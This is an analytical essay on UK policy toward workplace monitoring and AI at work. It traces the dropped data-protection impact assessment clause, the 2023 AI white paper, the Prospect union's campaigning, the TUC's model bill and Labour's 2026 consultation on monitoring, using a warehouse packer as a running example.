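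Whittingdale gave a fuller defence on 16 May 2023, less than a month after the select committee's report. He said organisations, with guidance from the regulator, were best placed to judge whether an activity was high risk. He called the duty to consult people "mandatory" and an unnecessary burden, and said the law already required processing to be fair and transparent. He said businesses should be free to consult their clients, but data protection law should not require them to.

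The word "mandatory" overstated the duty, which applied only where appropriate. Peacock, who wanted to keep the duty, said more cautiously that the law "encouraged" consultation. Whittingdale's example of clients also left out employees, who cannot go elsewhere as easily.

Peacock forced a vote on an amendment to keep the DPIA and lost. She had also proposed that public bodies should publish their assessments. Whittingdale objected that this would burden schools and hospitals, and that people could already get them through freedom of information requests. But most of Prospect's members work in the private sector, where freedom of information law generally does not apply. Peacock did not press the proposal.

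The Business and Trade Committee, as the select committee was now called, published the government's reply on 20 July 2023 in *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023). The contents list of UK Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Explanatory Notes* (2023) shows that the bill still contained "Assessment of high risk processing", as clause 20, when it reached the Lords that December. The clause lapsed with the rest of the bill in May 2024.

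Labour revived the bill's Articles 22A to 22D in the 2025 Act but not this clause. The official text of Article 35, up to date to 16 July 2026, still requires a DPIA and keeps the three listed cases, the proportionality test and the duties to seek views and carry out reviews. According to the ICO's *Data Protection Impact Assessments (DPIAs)*, all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, so none is still to come that would remove the duty. Employers can also still rely on the words "where appropriate", unless the government's 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring leads to a firmer rule.

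## The white paper and the call for enforceable law

Unlike the data bill, which would have weakened workers' existing rights, the white paper left those rights intact, but the unions complained that it gave workers no new rights they could enforce.

### Five principles and no new powers

The white paper set out five principles for AI. Systems should be safe, secure and reliable, and open enough for people to understand how they are used. They should treat people fairly, and someone should be accountable for them. People should be able to contest harmful outcomes and get redress. Existing regulators were to interpret these principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. A new team in central government would monitor risks across the economy and help the regulators coordinate.

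None of this needed an Act of Parliament. Ministers expected to legislate later to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, once they had seen how the scheme worked without that duty. The duty would have been fairly light, since a regulator would have had to consider the principles but could have given more weight to something else. It would also have applied only to regulators, so an employer that ignored the principles would not have broken it.

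In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the UK government explained why it preferred a scheme without statutory force. AI was changing quickly, and ministers thought such a scheme would be easier to adapt. They wanted to avoid "unnecessary blanket rules" for every AI system regardless of its use. They also argued that if they acted before they understood the risks, the country would miss some of the benefits and find it harder to respond to new dangers. Meanwhile, existing law, including data protection law, would still apply.

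These are decent reasons for not writing a detailed statute about chatbots in spring 2023. They are weaker reasons for not legislating on workplace monitoring, because employers had been tracking vans and timing tasks for years and the risks were known. The scheme also relied on each use of AI having a suitable regulator, which was a problem for AI used at work.

### Who would act on an unfair appraisal?

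Suppose the warehouse company uses its packing scores in annual appraisals. One packer usually gets the bulky items, packs fewer of them and scores badly. A manager copies the score into the appraisal, and the packer misses out on a promotion. The principles describe this problem well, since the score is arguably unfair and the packer has no clear way to contest it. But no regulator had the job of putting it right:

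- The ICO could investigate whether the company had used the packer's data fairly and accurately, and could order changes. It could not award compensation or reopen the promotion.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could act only if there was a link to discrimination, for example if the scores put disabled packers at a disadvantage.
- The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) could deal with an unsafe pace of work, but not with an inaccurate appraisal.
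- Acas, the public body that helps to settle workplace disputes, could advise and conciliate. It could not order the company to do anything.

The packer could not simply go to an employment tribunal either, because a bad appraisal is not in itself grounds for a claim. It was unclear at first whether the scheme included the HSE, and Prospect's *It's vital workers are informed about and involved in designing workplace monitoring* quotes a select committee that asked the government to clarify this. Ministers later included the HSE, the EHRC and the ICO among the regulators they asked to publish plans for AI.

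In its own submission, *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, the TUC agreed with the government that rules should depend on context, but said the white paper had no specific provision for the workplace, which it called a serious omission. It named the EHRC and the ICO as the main regulators for employment, and said regulators' powers would need amending and someone would have to decide which of them should lead. It thought a duty to have regard to the principles would be "a step in the right direction", but also wanted new employment rights.

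The TUC also pointed out that the ICO had decided 84 matters in the previous year, while employment tribunals in England and Wales had produced 11,155 judgments. Tribunals hear every kind of employment claim, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap helps explain why the unions wanted rights that workers could enforce at a tribunal.

Prospect belongs to the TUC and shared much of this view, but it does not seem to have published its own submission. The government's list of respondents omits both Prospect and the TUC, but it covers only those who used the online survey, so Prospect may still have sent one. Its record on the white paper therefore consists of public statements, mostly by Pakes.

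### What Pakes asked for

On 18 April 2023, the day after the data bill's second reading, Pakes spoke at a TUC conference on AI at work. According to Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023), he spoke mainly about power. He said AI could now hire, manage and fire people, but there was still "a boss who sits behind it", and unions wanted to fix workers' relationship with that boss. He complained that unions had no seat on the AI Council, which advised the government, and that the government's AI strategy did not mention them. He also said British regulators "generally don't stand up for workers", and he wanted regulators that would "recognise, hear and represent us".

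This was a bigger objection than the lack of statutory force. If regulators do not represent workers, a legal duty to consider five principles will do little to change that. Pakes offered health and safety as an alternative model, crediting Britain's good record there partly to workers' involvement in managing risk. The comparison supports his case because employers already have a legal duty to consult staff on health and safety.

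Three weeks later he told the bill committee that these rules probably belonged in an employment bill. That was consistent with the speech, since employment law is the obvious place to deal with relations between bosses and workers.

Prospect then looked for public support. The polling company Opinium surveyed workers for the union in May 2023, and the results appeared on 1 June in Prospect's *Public call for government regulation of generative AI at work* (2023):

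- 58% thought the government should set rules on generative AI at work to protect jobs. 12% thought it should not interfere, because the benefits were likely to outweigh the costs.
- 62% would be uncomfortable with algorithms, rather than people, deciding whom to hire and promote. 17% would be comfortable.
- 45% did not expect their employer to involve them in decisions about new technology.

The union commissioned the poll, and its announcement does not give the sample size. The wording of the main question also favoured regulation, because it mentioned protecting jobs, which few workers would oppose. Anyone who chose the other answer also had to accept a claim about costs and benefits. The question was about generative AI such as ChatGPT, while most of Pakes's complaints were about monitoring software. The question on hiring and promotion is better evidence for his case, because it was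 about the practice itself and the margin was wide.

Pakes commented on the poll in Computer Weekly, asking the government to work with workers and companies on "new rules to make sure technology is used fairly". Prospect (2023) published a similar statement from him on 31 August, after the Commons science committee reported on AI. He said Britain risked missing out on the technology's benefits without clearer rules, including rules on retraining and employment protections. He also wanted unions at the AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was to host that November.

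When Sunak gave a speech on AI, Pakes said its use was far outpacing the government's attempts to regulate it. His statement, in Bectu's *No review of AI legislation can be effective without proper consultation*, acknowledged that AI could improve work, but warned that it could worsen prejudice in recruitment and disciplinary cases. (Bectu is Prospect's section for media and entertainment workers.)

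Prospect was also one of more than 100 organisations that signed an open letter accusing Sunak of marginalising workers and communities at the summit. On the day the summit opened, Pakes told Davenport in an interview, *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union on the government’s ‘narrow and restricted’ AI*, that talk of AI destroying the world was a convenient way of overlooking what it was already doing to people's jobs. He called this "a deliberate strategy" but offered no evidence of intent, and a government can worry about both catastrophe and jobs. The gap in the white paper gave more support to his complaint that ministers had neglected work. He also praised Labour's approach as pro-business and pro-worker, and became a Labour MP within eight months.

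In all these statements Pakes was clear that unions should help make the rules, but he said much less about what the rules should contain.

### The government's response

The UK government reported that most respondents to the consultation question on a statutory duty for regulators supported the duty. Most respondents also said that people harmed by AI did not have adequate ways to seek redress. Ministers replied that they would "not rush to legislate". They still expected to introduce the duty eventually, but would first study the plans they had requested from regulators by 30 April 2024. They also gave regulators £10 million to build expertise.

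The response named surveillance and discrimination in recruitment as risks at work, and said growth from AI must not come at the expense of employment rights. It described existing employment law and the tribunals as a strong foundation. Its only new measure on these risks was updated guidance on AI in recruitment and human resources, due that spring.

Ministers made a case for binding rules on AI, but only for the small number of companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. Those rules would not have applied to an employer that bought scoring software. In the Commons, ministers had presented the data bill's changes on automated decisions as clarification, but the response acknowledged that the bill would "expand the lawful bases" for such decisions.

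The Conservatives lost office that July without having introduced the duty on regulators.

### The TUC's model bill

The TUC started drafting its own legislation in September 2023 and published it in April 2024 as the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. The barristers Allen and Masters turned TUC policy into clauses that a government could put before Parliament. Prospect sat on the advisory committee, along with other unions, MPs from several parties, the trade body techUK and the CIPD, which represents human resources managers. According to the published text, the policy was the TUC's and not necessarily the committee members'.

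Most of the bill applies to "high-risk" decisions, which are those that could have legal or similarly significant effects on a worker or jobseeker. This resembles the test in Article 22, with one large difference: the bill covers decisions that AI supports as well as those it takes alone. An employer could not escape it by having a manager make the final decision. Its main provisions are:

- An employer must assess the risks before using AI for high-risk decisions, and again at least every 12 months.
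- It must consult workers directly. Where existing duties of collective consultation apply, it must also start consulting the union at least a month in advance and repeat this every year.
- Workers can ask for a human to reconsider a high-risk decision, and for a personal explanation if the decision may harm them.
- Dismissing an employee through unfair reliance on such a decision is automatically unfair.
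- In discrimination cases the employer must prove that its system did not discriminate, though it has a defence if it bought the system and audited it properly.

Workers could enforce all this in an employment tribunal, where each side normally pays its own costs. The bill would also ban emotion recognition technology in high-risk decisions that may harm workers, and let ministers exempt very small businesses from some duties.

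For the packer, this would be much better than the white paper. The company would have to consult before using the scores for promotions, and the packer could demand an explanation and a human review. But the bill, which Prospect helped to prepare, applies only to AI, defined as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A program that just divides parcels by hours might not qualify, and a GPS tracker that a manager checks by eye might not either. The bill could therefore leave out some of the monitoring that Prospect's members complained about.

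Prospect later adopted the bill as its own policy. Its *AI and tech at work* calls on the government to implement the bill "in full". It also says that workers should own the data their employers collect about them, and that employers should collect only what workers have agreed to. The demand for workers' agreement is hard to reconcile with Pakes's warning to the bill committee about consent at work.

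### Labour's consultation on monitoring

Labour came to power with a more specific promise than any in the white paper. Its Plan to Make Work Pay said employers should have to consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology, aiming for agreement with unions or, where there was no union, elected staff representatives. *Negotiating the future of work surveillance*, by the think tank IPPR, called the commitment significant because British law gave workers so little say. But Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* notes that the government did not include it in the Employment Rights Act 2025.

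Prospect's public tone was warmer under Labour. When the government announced its plan for AI and growth in January 2025, Mike Clancy, the general secretary, welcomed it in Prospect's *UK can benefit from AI but we need fairness, transparency* (2025). He called for the state, business and workers to develop the technology together, but did not mention the model bill.

The UK government consulted on worker monitoring from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Its paper, *Make Work Pay* (2026), covers digital tools that collect or analyse information about workers or help to make decisions about them, whether or not they use AI. It proposes eight principles for employers. One is "worker engagement and voice", which the TUC had listed as missing from the white paper's five principles. Ministers asked how much legal force, if any, the new principles should have.

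| Option | What employers would have to do | What would happen if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory code of practice, with guidance | Nothing new in law, but the code would set standards based on the principles | A tribunal could increase compensation by up to 25%, if the worker won an existing type of claim |
| Duty to consult and negotiate | Consult unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring, with a view to agreement | A tribunal could penalise the failure to consult, but probably not block the technology |
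| Guidance alone | Nothing new in law | No penalty |

The code could increase the compensation of someone who has lost their job. If a packer won £10,000 for unfair dismissal and the company had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could raise the award to as much as £12,500. But a packer who only missed a promotion would probably have no claim that the increase could apply to. A duty to consult would apply earlier, when representatives could point out that the scores penalise whoever packs the bulky items. The company could still go ahead after hearing them.

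Only the duty matches what Labour had promised. The government nevertheless says in the consultation paper that it has no settled preference, and that doing nothing "remains a legitimate outcome". It raises some fair objections to a duty. Monitoring often arrives through software updates, so it may be unclear when an employer has to consult, and small firms may lack the staff to consult properly. A duty would also need an Act of Parliament and be hard to apply to delivery riders and others who work through apps and often have no representatives.

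Estimates in the paper of how many employers monitor staff range from 20% to 85%, and the link for the lowest figure leads to Prospect's survey of technology workers. A survey of one industry cannot give a reliable national minimum, and according to the paper, the true extent of monitoring is unclear.

On the day the consultation opened, the Labour MP Justin Madders asked the employment rights minister, Kate Dearden, whether she planned to legislate on the imbalance of power between employers and workers. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she said the government was building its evidence and had put forward a range of options, but she did not commit to legislating.

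The TUC replied in *Make Work Pay*, and the CWU, the postal and telecoms union, also replied. *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (CWU Eastern No5 Branch, 2026) summarises the union's argument that monitoring increases stress and sickness absence, harming employers as well as workers. Prospect does not appear to have published a reply. On 3 December, Hodge (2026) reported in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* that the government was still considering what to do.
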